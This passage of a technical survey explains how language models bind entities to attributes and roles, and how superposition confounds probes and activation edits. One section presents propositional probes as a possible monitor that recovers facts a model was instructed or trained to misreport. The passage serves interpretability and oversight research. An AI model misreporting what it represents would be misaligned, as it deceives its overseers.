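Lepori and colleagues ran the test on two kinds of image network and on a small version of BERT, which had to find the ungrammatical sentence among four. A third kind of image network never learned the tasks. The results were generally what we would expect if the networks used separate subroutines. The separation was clear in every model for some combinations of network and task but mixed for others, and most models did not divide the task perfectly. BERT's subroutines were more consistently separate when it had first been trained on general language.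 The image task doesn't require a network to bind anything to a role, because "inside and touching" is an unordered pair of conditions.

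## Evidence on how language models tie attributes and roles to entities

McCoy and colleagues' edits to GPT-OSS suggested that the model stores a word's identity mostly at the word's own token. A transformer that reads "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome" could therefore leave each name and city at its own token and add only markers of which name goes with which city. Experiments since 2023 have found such markers in many language models, although the markers become less reliable as a text mentions more people.

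### A tag shared by two tokens

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model gives each pair an abstract tag, which they called a binding ID. The vector at each word is then the sum of a content vector and a tag vector:

Alice: *f*(Alice) + *b*(1)

Paris: *g*(Paris) + *c*(1)

Bob: *f*(Bob) + *b*(2)

Rome: *g*(Rome) + *c*(2)

The tags depend only on the order of the pairs, so Alice would get *b*(2) if the text mentioned Bob first. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the city whose tag matches his. The vectors *b*(2) and *c*(2) can differ, as long as later layers can match them.

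Most of the experiments used LLaMA 30B and short texts saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, without naming either city. When asked which city Bob lives in, the model should answer "Bangkok".

The hypothesis predicts that the vector at "France" contains nothing about Alice that affects the answer. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt replaced that vector with the one at the first country in another text, such as "Italy" in a text about Carol and Dan, and kept the other vectors fixed. If the new vector had linked Italy to Carol, the model should have been unable to answer where Alice lived. Instead, it placed Alice in Rome, and its answers about Bob stayed the same. They called this property factorizability.

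The model might still have matched each name with the nearest country. LLaMA uses position only when attention compares tokens, so the researchers could change a vector's apparent position without changing the vector. They gradually swapped the positions of the two names, and the answers barely changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, because the model slightly favoured whichever country came later, no matter whom the question was about.

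The most direct test swapped the tags. Averaging over 500 texts cancels the content of the words and leaves an estimate of *b*(2) − *b*(1). Adding this difference to the first name's vector and subtracting it from the second's should swap their tags. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original text, corrected for its preference for later countries.

| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
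|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping both sets of tags matched them up again and the model recovered, so the edits had not simply damaged it. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

The tags also worked across tasks. With three pairs in the text, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the original tags with tags estimated from other kinds of text. Accuracy was 0.80 with tags from sentences about people's favourite foods and 0.71 with tags from sentences about coloured shapes, compared with 0.88 for the task's own tags and 0.33 for guessing. Tags from sentences that contain both pairs, of the form "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively", scored 0.87, so the tags don't just mark which words share a sentence.

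Multiple-choice questions were an exception. Feng and Steinhardt gave another model, Tulu 13B, two labelled options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review to classify. They then replaced the vectors at the end of the word "Negative" with those from a text in which that option had the label A. This almost completely changed which label the model gave. Under the tag hypothesis, it should have changed nothing, because the word and its place in the list were the same in both texts. The vector at the option must therefore have contained the label itself, which Feng and Steinhardt called direct binding.

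### Reading out whole propositions

If matching tags tie words together, a probe could find the words and then use the tags to pair them. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built such a probe for Tulu 2 13B. Its output is a list of statements such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos). It works in three steps:

1. Linear probes check every token for a name, country, occupation or food from a fixed list.
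2. For each country, occupation or food, a similarity score finds the name whose tag matches best.
3. The type of word supplies the relation. A country gives LivesIn, for example, and an occupation gives WorksAs.

The similarity score needs to respond to tags and ignore content. To find the right directions, Feng and colleagues started with two pairs and moved all the tags to their midpoints, which should leave the model guessing. They then considered small changes, *x* to a name's vector and *y* to its country's vector, with opposite changes to the other pair. If the changes amount to matching tags, the average probability of the right answer should rise above one half:

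*F*(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0.5 + *x*ᵀ*Hy*

The matrix *H* describes which changes match. The researchers computed it from the second derivatives of *F* and kept its 50 most important directions out of 5,120. Swapping two people's vectors along only these directions was enough to swap their countries. This also worked for a third person, although they had computed *H* from texts with two people. Distributed alignment search, trained on the same kind of text, found directions that could not swap the second and third people's countries.

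They fitted the probe to simple templates and tested it on short stories and Spanish translations. Each text contained six facts about two people. For comparison, they also asked the model about each fact. "Exact" is the proportion of texts for which all six statements were right and there were no extra ones. "Overlap" is the number of statements on both the probe's list and the correct list, divided by the number on at least one of them.

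| Text | Probe: exact | Probe: overlap | Asking the model: exact | Asking the model: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Spanish | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Templates after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Spanish, after training to answer falsely | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A probe that found all six words but paired them with names at random would get about three statements right and three wrong. Its list and the correct one would share three of nine distinct statements, an overlap of 0.33. The probe scored 0.33 on the templates when the researchers replaced the 50 directions with random ones, so the overlap above that level depends on binding.

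The probe might be useful for monitoring, since in the last two rows it could recover facts that the model's answers misreported. The instruction to answer the opposite is weak evidence for this, because a model that gives wrong answers in that test is following the instruction. Training the model to answer falsely in Spanish is closer to hidden misreporting, but the probe rarely got a whole text right in that case. In texts with three people, the similarity score didn't clearly separate the second person from the third, even though swaps along the same directions did.

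### Position, content and pointers

Tags that follow the order of the pairs should become harder to distinguish as a list grows. Feng and Steinhardt had already found that the model confused two tags when they were close together. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups of words in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They compared three ways in which a model could find the answer to "What does Tim love?":

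- By position: it works out that Tim is in the fourth pair and retrieves the fourth thing loved. Position here means the pair's number in the list.
- By content: it looks for the thing that belongs with "Tim". This requires the vector at "tea" to contain information about Tim.
- By pointer: it has already obtained a reference that leads to "tea", and follows it.

Pointers are useful because the vector at "Tim" in "Tim loves tea" can't contain anything about tea, which comes later. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model can instead store a pointer to "Tim" at "tea" and retrieve it when "tea" appears in the question.

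Normally all three methods give the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the vector at the last token of one prompt into another. The model was answering "What does Tim love?" about this list:

Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea.

The copied vector came from the question "What does Ann love?" about a different list:

Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea.

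The model should now answer "jam" if the vector encodes "second pair", "ale" if it encodes "whatever belongs with Ann", and "pie" if it encodes a pointer to "pie".

With 20 groups, position almost completely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups near the predicted one, as if the model encoded position only roughly. Position's influence in the middle declined gradually as the lists grew from three groups to 20. There, models relied more on content when the answer came last in its group and more on pointers when it came first.

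It could be hard to tell whether the copied vector held a pointer to "pie" or the answer "pie" itself, so the researchers repeated the test with "cod", a word that was not in the list the model was reading. The model didn't answer "cod". This is the expected result if the vector held a pointer, because the pointer would have nothing to point to. When they copied the vector from one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, it did answer "cod".

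Gur-Arieh and colleagues then fitted a formula for the score of each possible answer *i*:

score(*i*) = a bell curve centred on the position + a bonus if content picks *i* + a bonus if the pointer picks *i*

The formula's predictions had a similarity of about 0.95 to the answers of Gemma 2 2B, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that used position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating every answer as equally likely. Position may still be useful in ordinary text, because these scores come from cases in which the three methods disagree. When position agreed with whichever of the other two methods mattered more, the language model consistently gave the answer they shared.

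Adding irrelevant sentences between the groups weakened retrieval by content. With 10,000 tokens of padding, almost no information about position remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The researchers suggest this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

### Tags with two coordinates

When a text gives several facts about each person, a model needs to tag each fact with the relation as well as the person. In "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm", Phoenix is where Sean is from and Perm is where he lives. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found that the vector at each city encodes two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation. If the text goes on to say that Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin, Berlin is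 at (2, 2), the second person and the second relation.

The researchers used a form of linear regression to predict these numbers from vectors in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. A few directions were enough for an almost perfect fit. On a plot of the two most predictive directions, the attributes formed a grid, with people along one axis and relations along the other. When the researchers moved Berlin's vector across this plane, the model's score for "Berlin" as the answer was highest when the vector was in Berlin's cell and fell as it moved away. Changes along random directions had little or no effect on accuracy.

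These edits show that the model uses the directions. The grid is weaker evidence that each tag combines a person part with a relation part, because two directions could arrange even nine unrelated tags in a perfect grid. If the tags all had length 1 and were at right angles to one another, the first direction would be the sum of the tags, each multiplied by its person number. The dot product of this sum with any tag is that tag's person number, and the same method gives a second direction for relations. A better test would withhold one cell from the regression and predict where it falls. Dai and colleagues came close to this when they fitted the regression to texts with some facts removed and applied it to complete texts, where it explained about 80% of the variation in the numbers.

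A pattern that probes can read may also play no part in the model's answers. *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, a personal blog post by jackransome, describes probes that found a clear geometric pattern in a language model's order tags, but edits showed that the pattern was not causally relevant.

### Whether tags are structured representations

Binding IDs meet several of the criteria for structure. The content vector for Alice is the same whatever her tag, so the representation reuses its parts. Matching tags is a general rule that works for new names and countries. Later layers use the match, since swapping the tags swaps the answers. Binding IDs also meet the criterion that parts be present in the whole, if the whole is the series of token vectors, because each word remains at its own token.

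No single vector meets these criteria, however. The vector at "Paris" contains two one-place features, roughly "Paris" and "belongs to the first pair". It binds Paris to Alice without containing Alice. Adding up the vectors for all four words gives

*f*(Alice) + *f*(Bob) + *g*(Paris) + *g*(Rome) + *b*(1) + *b*(2) + *c*(1) + *c*(2)

This sum would be the same if Alice lived in Rome and Bob in Paris, because the structure depends on which tag is at which token.

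*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes probing experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, using texts that described a series of operations on seven boxes, each containing up to three objects. The probing results showed that the vector at the final token did not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes.

In both retrieval by content and direct binding, the vector at one word contains information about its partner. A model that stores "Ann" at "ale" therefore has to distinguish the word itself from its partner. It could do this with a role for each, as in a tensor product representation, or with an unrelated feature for every possible partner. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' experiments don't show which of these methods models use.

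A shared tag also doesn't show how two words are related. Propositional probes avoid this problem because a person and a country can be related in only one way in their texts. In "Alice phoned Bob", a tag shared by the two names wouldn't show who phoned whom. The model could use different tags for the two roles, or encode the roles in some other way.

### Roles in the verbalizable workspace

Dawlah and colleagues looked for such roles in the verbalizable workspace, the readable part of the residual stream that Gurnee and colleagues proposed for audits. For each word in the vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues' method finds a direction that, on average, raises the word's score in the model's output. The workspace part of a vector is the best approximation of that vector using a few of these directions (16 in the probing tests). This part accounts for 6 to 7% of the variance in activations, but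 swapping concepts within it strongly affects the output.

The sentences came in families of four, which crossed a person's role with their position:

| | Doctor mentioned first | Doctor mentioned second |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is the agent | The doctor treated the lawyer. | The lawyer was treated by the doctor. |
| Doctor is the patient | The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | The lawyer treated the doctor. |

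Averaging over position removes the effect of word order. The main set had 600 families in four grammatical patterns, built from three pairs of nouns such as "doctor" and "nurse". The researchers tested Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 3 12B and an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B. The table gives the range of the probes' accuracies across the three models, where guessing gives 0.50. It also includes the accuracies for a random subspace of the same size as the workspace.

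| Source of the probe's input | End of sentence, familiar noun pairs | At the noun, unfamiliar noun pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 0.975–0.989 | 0.594–0.644 |
| Vector without its workspace part | 0.949–0.984 | 0.603–0.626 |
| Random subspace | 0.589–0.643 | 0.575–0.713 |
| Workspace part | 0.573–0.587 | 0.510–0.524 |

More flexible probes did no better on the workspace than on the random subspace. This would be expected if the model marks roles with abstract tags, since a tag such as "agent of this verb" need not correspond to any word in the vocabulary.

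The high scores in the first column don't show that the models have a general code for roles. When Dawlah and colleagues tested the probes on unfamiliar noun pairs at the end of the sentence, accuracy on the whole vector fell to 0.283, well below chance. They attribute the drop to the test's design. The label indicates whether one chosen noun is the agent, and a probe has no obvious way to distinguish that noun from the other when both are unfamiliar.

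Reading the vector at the noun avoids this problem, but the noun can come before the words that reveal its role. "The doctor treated" and "The doctor was treated" begin with the same two words, so a model that processes text from left to right produces identical vectors at "doctor". A probe can do no better than chance on these sentences, which limits its accuracy in this family to 0.75. The scores of about 0.6 for unfamiliar nouns are therefore stronger than they look, but they are still only modest evidence for a role code that works across nouns.

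### Changing the answer without changing the role

Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles. For each noun, they fitted a direction that raised its score relative to the other noun's as the answer to "Who treated someone?" In Gemma 3 12B, pushing the vector in this direction raised the log-odds of the noun by 0.94, and pushing it the other way lowered them by 0.99. A push of the same size in a random direction changed them by 0.01. The larger Gemma model could also be steered in both directions, but Qwen could not.

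Such a push could make the model output "doctor" more often without changing who it represents as the agent. The researchers therefore compared sentences where the doctor was the agent with sentences where the doctor was the patient (the one acted on). A push that merely favours the word "doctor" should affect both about equally, whereas one that makes the doctor the agent should have more effect where the doctor was the patient, narrowing the gap between the two kinds of sentence.

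The gap changed no more than it did under the controls, which included random directions and the direction for a noun that wasn't in the sentence, such as "chef". A positive binding score would indicate a change of role. In the larger Gemma model, the score was −0.181 at the strongest setting and −0.216 with the absent noun's direction. So the pushes changed what two of the models reported about roles, but there was no sign that they changed the binding.

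This negative result may have occurred because the edits to roles were too weak. To check the strength of their editing method, the researchers tried to replace one noun with another inside the workspace. The probability of the new noun rose by less than half a percentage point in every model, far short of the five-point minimum they had set.

Finally, they removed the ten most active workspace directions at the noun. In the larger Gemma model, accuracy on roles fell from 0.990 to 0.740. The model could still match a person to a professional description 92% of the time, and removing ten random directions did almost no damage to binding. The result held for three versions of the workspace. Qwen's accuracy on roles barely changed, from 0.790 to 0.768. The smaller Gemma model's accuracy on roles fell from 0.883 to 0.736, but it also became worse at matching people to descriptions, so the damage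 may not have been specific to binding.

Only one of the three models therefore gives clear evidence that the workspace matters for binding. That model is the only instruction-tuned one and is larger than the other Gemma model, so the study doesn't separate the effects of instruction tuning and size. The damage is compatible with the poor probe results, because binding could depend on something else in the workspace, such as a noun's identity, even if the workspace doesn't contain the role.

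### What a full readout would require

A monitor needs more than a probe that reads every role correctly. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes concepts, propositions and attitudes to propositions. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, a system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If it represents that members of some group are often denied loans, it could be treating this as true, as a goal, or as a supposition for the sake of argument.

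Chalmers proposes the long-term aim of "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. For example, the log would show that the system has one proposition as a goal and gives another a probability of one in four. Beliefs and desires are usually understood as states of a mind, but the proposal doesn't require AI systems to have minds, because Chalmers also allows for "generalized" attitudes, such as a thermostat's goal of reaching a set temperature.

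Propositional probes supply part of such a record. They combine concepts into simple statements, but can't represent "not", "if" or one statement inside another, as in "Alice thinks that Bob lives in Rome". They also don't identify the model's attitude toward a statement. A probe that returns WorksAs(Greg, nurse) shows that the activations contain this content from the text, but the model might be treating it as fact, fiction or a doubtful claim.

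Some attitudes may not appear in activations. Chalmers separates active judgements, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing beliefs, which it would encode in its weights. A model can have learned that Paris is the capital of France without representing that fact while answering a question about cooking. A log built only from activations would omit such a belief until the text made it active.

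## How superposition distorts the tests

Most of the worked examples so far used a vector that encoded only one sentence. A language model's activation vector also encodes the topic, the tone, the language and much more, often in superposition. Reading one feature then also picks up others, and editing it disturbs them. These errors can hide a structured code or make one seem present when it isn't.

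### How much noise other features add

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. If two random vectors have length 1 and we rotate the axes so that the first vector is (1, 0, 0, …), their dot product, or overlap, is the first number of the second vector. The squares of that vector's *d* numbers add up to 1, so each square averages 1/*d* and each number has a typical size of 1/√*d*. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap is 1/64, or about 0.016.

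To read feature *i* from an activation vector, one can take the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction *v*ᵢ. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split such a reading into signal, cross-talk and a residual that no feature accounts for:

reading of *i* = *x*ᵢ + (sum over other features *j* of *x*ⱼ(*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ)) + residual

Suppose *k* other features are active, each with strength 1. Each adds a random positive or negative amount of about 1/√*d*. These amounts partly cancel. Their variances add, so the total noise is about √(*k*/*d*). With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the noise is 10/64, or about 0.16, against a signal of 1. *Superposed Latent Autoencoder* (2026) derives the same expression for codes combined by random binding. The total interference can be larger than the signal (100 such features add up to a vector of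 length about 10), but little of it lies along any one direction.

Noise of 0.16 hardly matters when testing for a single feature. If a reading above 0.5 counts as "present", an absent feature passes only when the noise exceeds 3.2 standard deviations, which happens about 0.07% of the time. But if the model has 50,000 features, a list of everything above 0.5 would contain about 34 absent features along with the 100 present ones. With a million features, the absent features on the list would outnumber the present ones by almost seven to one.

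Training can't make the typical overlap much smaller than it is for random directions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses a classical result that the largest overlap among *n* directions in *d* dimensions is at least √((*n* − *d*)/(*d*(*n* − 1))). Shi and colleagues' bound on the total overlap implies the same minimum for the root-mean-square overlap. For 50,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, this minimum is 0.0150, compared with 0.0156 for random directions. Training does affect which features overlap. In the networks in the scaling study, the most important features were nearly at right angles and the less important ones overlapped more.

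### Why training packs sparse features together

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues explained superposition in their toy networks as a balance between two effects. Representing another feature reduces the network's error, but the resulting interference increases it. If the decoder only computes weighted sums, representing more features than dimensions never reduces the error overall. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, changes this by removing negative interference. A negative constant added before the ReLU also removes small positive interference.

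Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share one number. Each feature is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. If the network stores only one feature and always reads the other as 0, its average squared error is *p*. It could instead store *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ and read positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second. This fails only when both features are active and cancel out, so the error is 2*p*². Superposition therefore has a lower error whenever *p* is below one half, and at *p* = 1% its error is one fiftieth as large.

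Elhage and colleagues found many such opposite pairs when they trained a network to represent 400 features in 30 dimensions. At other levels of sparsity, features formed triangles, pentagons or tetrahedra. The researchers suspected that these neat shapes were partly specific to the toy network.

### Composition and superposition compete

Superposition works because few features are active together, whereas a structured code depends on combining parts. Olah describes this conflict by counting patterns. Twenty on-or-off neurons can form 2²⁰ patterns, or about a million. If features can occur in any combination, the neurons can store only 20 of them, because *n* features need 2ⁿ patterns. They can store about a million features if no two ever occur together, and 1,448 if exactly two are active at a time, since that many features form just under 2²⁰ pairs. These are limits on storage, and reading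 the features back at such densities requires a nonlinear decoder.

A short sentence uses only a few of a million possible word-role pairs, so a network could represent the pairs in fewer dimensions than there are pairs, whether or not it builds them from shared parts. Superposition therefore makes it more feasible for a network to give each pair its own arbitrary feature. This works less well for a long text that activates many pairs at once, because by the formula above, four times as many active pairs produce twice as much noise.

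### Binding changes the interference

The estimate of √(*k*/*d*) assumes unrelated directions. In a tensor product representation (TPR), pairs that share a filler or a role are related. The overlap of two pairs in an undistorted TPR, one with no further linear transformation, is the overlap of their fillers times the overlap of their roles:

(*f* ⊗ *r*) · (*f*′ ⊗ *r*′) = (*f* · *f*′)(*r* · *r*′)

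Suppose all the vectors have length 1, with an overlap of 0.6 between cats and dogs and 0.5 between subject and object. Then cats-as-subject overlaps with dogs-as-subject by 0.6, with cats-as-object by 0.5 and with dogs-as-object by 0.3. To find the subject of "cats chase dogs", leaving out the verb, one might take the dot product of the activation with each pair vector:

cats-as-subject: 1 + 0.3 = 1.3

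dogs-as-subject: 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1

The right answer's margin is only 0.2, whereas it would be 1 if the pairs were at right angles. With the smaller margin, noise from 100 unrelated features in 4,096 dimensions would produce the wrong subject about 8% of the time, compared with about three times in a million for pairs at right angles.

Unbinding does better because the subject's unbinding vector has a dot product of 0 with the object role. But it is longer than the role vector, so it magnifies the noise by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²) when two roles overlap by ρ. In this example, the error rate falls to about 0.7%. If subject and object overlapped by 0.9, the error rate would be about 11%, so similar roles remain hard to separate even with the correct unbinding vector.

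Pairs that share a filler or a role interfere much more than unrelated pairs, even when the filler and role vectors are random. If each vector has 64 numbers, the tensor product of a filler and a role has 4,096. Two pairs with nothing in common then overlap by about 1/64, but two that share a filler or a role overlap by about 1/8. If each pair instead had its own random vector of 4,096 numbers, any two pairs would overlap by about 1/64, even if they shared a filler or a role.

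### Testing whether the overlaps factor

Elhage and colleagues listed a statistical test for superposition among their open questions. The product rule gives a test for one kind of structure within it. First estimate a vector for each pair, for example by regression on many sentences. Then arrange the overlaps with one row for every two fillers and one column for every two roles. For the example above, the table is:

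| | Subject and subject | Subject and object | Object and object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and cats | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Dogs and dogs | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Every row is a multiple of every other, so the table is the product of a table of filler overlaps and a table of role overlaps. If every sentence has exactly one subject, regression can't separate the subject pairs from the constant term. Subtracting the average vector for each role fixes this, and the remaining overlaps still factor into filler and role overlaps.

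An arbitrary table of pair features need not factor into word and role vectors. In the earlier example of pair features that pass a probe, cats-as-subject was (2, 1, 0, 0), cats-as-object was (0, 0, 1, 1) and dogs-as-object was (1, 0, 0, 1). The two cats vectors have a dot product of 0. If the table factored, the subject and object role vectors would therefore also have a dot product of 0, and so would cats-as-subject and dogs-as-object. But the dot product of cats-as-subject and dogs-as-object is 2.

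However, a code also passes trivially if all its pair vectors are at right angles, because every overlap between different pairs is then 0 and the table factors perfectly. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. A pass is therefore informative only if different pairs overlap by clearly more than 1/√*d* and the overlaps fit the product rule better after subtracting the overlap that random vectors would produce.

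A linear transformation can also cause the opposite error, making a structured code fail the test. A rotation preserves every overlap, and a transformation that acts on the fillers and roles separately changes the two smaller tables, but the large one still factors. A general matrix *W*, however, mixes fillers with roles. Suppose cats and dogs are at right angles, as are subject and object, and *W* triples the cell for cats-as-subject. That pair's self-overlap becomes 9, while those of the other pairs stay at 1. The product rule requires the self-overlaps of cats-as-subject and dogs-as-object to have the same product as those of cats-as-object and dogs-as-subject, but the products are 9 and 1. The code therefore fails the test even though it is still a linearly transformed TPR.

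Failing the test is therefore weak evidence against systematic binding. The networks that reversed lists of digits in 2018 fitted a TPR only after a linear transformation, but we can't tell from this whether their overlaps would factor, because even a rotation, which preserves overlaps, could have ruined the untransformed fit. Estimating *W* and undoing it helps only if a *W* estimated from some pairs predicts the overlaps of others, because a flexible enough *W* can also fit unrelated pair vectors.

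### Circles from a bag of words

Regular geometry can also arise without any structured code. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on Wikipedia text with the word order removed. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage. Each network compressed the input into a much shorter vector, then reconstructed the input using a ReLU. The researchers call this set-up bag-of-words superposition.

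In earlier toy networks, the features mostly occurred independently, so interference was harmful. Words in real text occur together, so their interference can help. A passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so an overlap between their two directions raises the reading for "Christmas" when that word is more likely to be present. The network reconstructed "Beatles" badly when it was the only word in the input, but in real passages that contained it, the surrounding words improved the reconstruction 81% of the time. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative constant suppressed the false signal.

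The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, similar to circles other researchers have found in language models. The circle formed because January appears with December and February more often than with August. It was already visible in a standard analysis of the word counts, before any network had processed them. A linear decoder could recover the months with an *R*² of 0.98. When the researchers gave the network more dimensions, the months moved apart and the circle disappeared, while the Roman numerals still formed an ordered pattern.

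This network doesn't represent order or roles, because its input contains neither. Finding that neighbouring positions form a circle or a line in a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a structured code for position. The same caution applies to the board-like geometry in the Othello model.

Some geometry does reflect how a network computes. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to say which compass quadrant one American city lies in relative to another. No pair of cities appeared twice, so co-occurrence could not have produced a map. Yet linear probes recovered the coordinates of cities withheld from the probes' training, with an average *R*² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the coordinate directions, and to 22% when they removed only those directions. To distinguish such geometry from the kind co-occurrence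 produces, they recommend checking whether it matches the pattern of co-occurrence. Editing the geometry then shows whether the network depends on it.

### Controls for each kind of evidence

A probe can score well by detecting its target feature's neighbours. If "doctor" is usually the agent in sentences about hospitals, the hospital direction helps the probe even if that direction doesn't encode roles. In a TPR, a probe for cats-as-subject also responds to cats-as-object if the two role vectors overlap. A test set can control for this by varying the neighbours independently of the target, including sentences that contain the neighbours but not the target.

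Interference can also make a probe score too low. In the example with two features in one number, the best linear probe has an *R*² of 0.5 however rare the features are, while a ReLU decoder reaches 0.99 when each feature is active 1% of the time. A researcher should therefore try a nonlinear probe before concluding that a feature is absent. The same probe should also be trained on random labels to check how much it learns by itself.

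Superposition can widen the gap between a formula's explained variance and its substitution accuracy. If an activation contains 100 independent features of equal variance, and three of them encode a sentence's structure, a formula for those three explains only 3% of the variance. A formula that misses only the feature distinguishing subject from object explains 99%.

A useful control keeps the remainder, which is the part of the activation that the formula misses. Researchers can subtract the formula's output for one sentence from that sentence's activation, add the remainder to the formula's output for a second sentence, and check which sentence the network's answer matches. If it matches the first, or if a probe can find the roles in the remainder alone, the formula has missed some of the structure.

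An edit disturbs other features in proportion to the edit's size. In 4,096 dimensions, an edit of length 1 along a random direction changes each other feature's reading by about 0.016. An edit of length 32 changes it by about 0.5, so roughly 16% of absent features would cross the threshold for counting as present. Swapping one filler for another, as in constituent surgery, keeps the edit close to the size of natural differences between sentences. Pushing an activation along a direction until the answer changes puts no such limit on the edit's size.

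The effect of an edit can also depend on its size in ways that simple interference doesn't predict. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered the model towards a different task but, added together, steered it towards an unrelated third. Training searched specifically for these vectors, so ordinary feature directions may not behave this way. Still, a successful edit at one strength is not enough to establish what a direction represents. Researchers should repeat an edit at several strengths, compare it with random edits of the same length, and measure properties that it should leave unchanged.

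Additivity, near-orthogonality and co-occurrence can each make pair features look like binding. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding an image network's vectors for an elephant and for a pink ball gives approximately its vector for a picture of both. The paper uses "superposition" in Smolensky's older sense, in which the code for "A and B" is the sum of the codes for A and B. A network would pass this test if it used pair features, or if it used separate features for elephant, pink and ball without binding pink to ball. In the Othello study, a small TPR probe could read random pair features because they were nearly orthogonal. Co-occurrence can also give pair features the regular geometry that shared parts would produce.

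Besides withholding pairs from the fit, researchers can run the same analysis on random pair vectors that occur with the same frequencies. Balancing the analyzed sentences removes correlations among them, but does not change the geometry that the network learned from correlated training data. Avoiding that geometry would require training a network on balanced data, which is practical only for small networks.

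An untrained copy of the network is a useful control for fits and edits as well as for probes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which standard analyses of brain scans similarly appeared to show that a dead salmon responded to photographs of people.

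### Cleaner neurons

Much of the early evidence for superposition came from neurons that responded to several unrelated things. These mixed responses don't prove superposition, because rotating a code whose features don't overlap also produces them. In recent work on language models, "neuron" usually means a unit in an MLP block, the part of each transformer layer that processes each token separately. Each such neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

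Several studies in 2026 found that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that MLP neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as SAE features do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) went further and argued that the field had misread its best-known examples of superposition. One was a circuit in an image network that seemed to store a car feature across several dog neurons for later layers to use. Cammarata, who helped discover the circuit, now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. That figure depends on what counts as one function, and the essay presents its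 view as a working hypothesis.

In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of another Qwen model and found that its loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found some neurons that each had unrelated functions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

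Sparsity seems to depend on model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

These findings weaken the argument from messy neurons to superposition, but there is still interference in the residual stream, where most tests for binding take place. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons that all write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions. That is 112 output vectors per dimension, so many must overlap even if every neuron has a single clear meaning. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) likewise expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons, partly because the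 stream needs more compression and partly because interference everywhere would create too much noise.

Readable neurons could still make binding easier to study. Researchers could check whether a neuron that responds to "cats" does so in every role or only when cats are the subject. Both kinds of neuron would be readable, so researchers can't infer structure from readability alone. If most such neurons responded to a word in only one role, that would suggest the network has features for word-role pairs. If they responded to the word in every role, the network would be reusing its code for the word, and researchers would still have to find out how it records the role.

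## Searching for structure without naming it in advance

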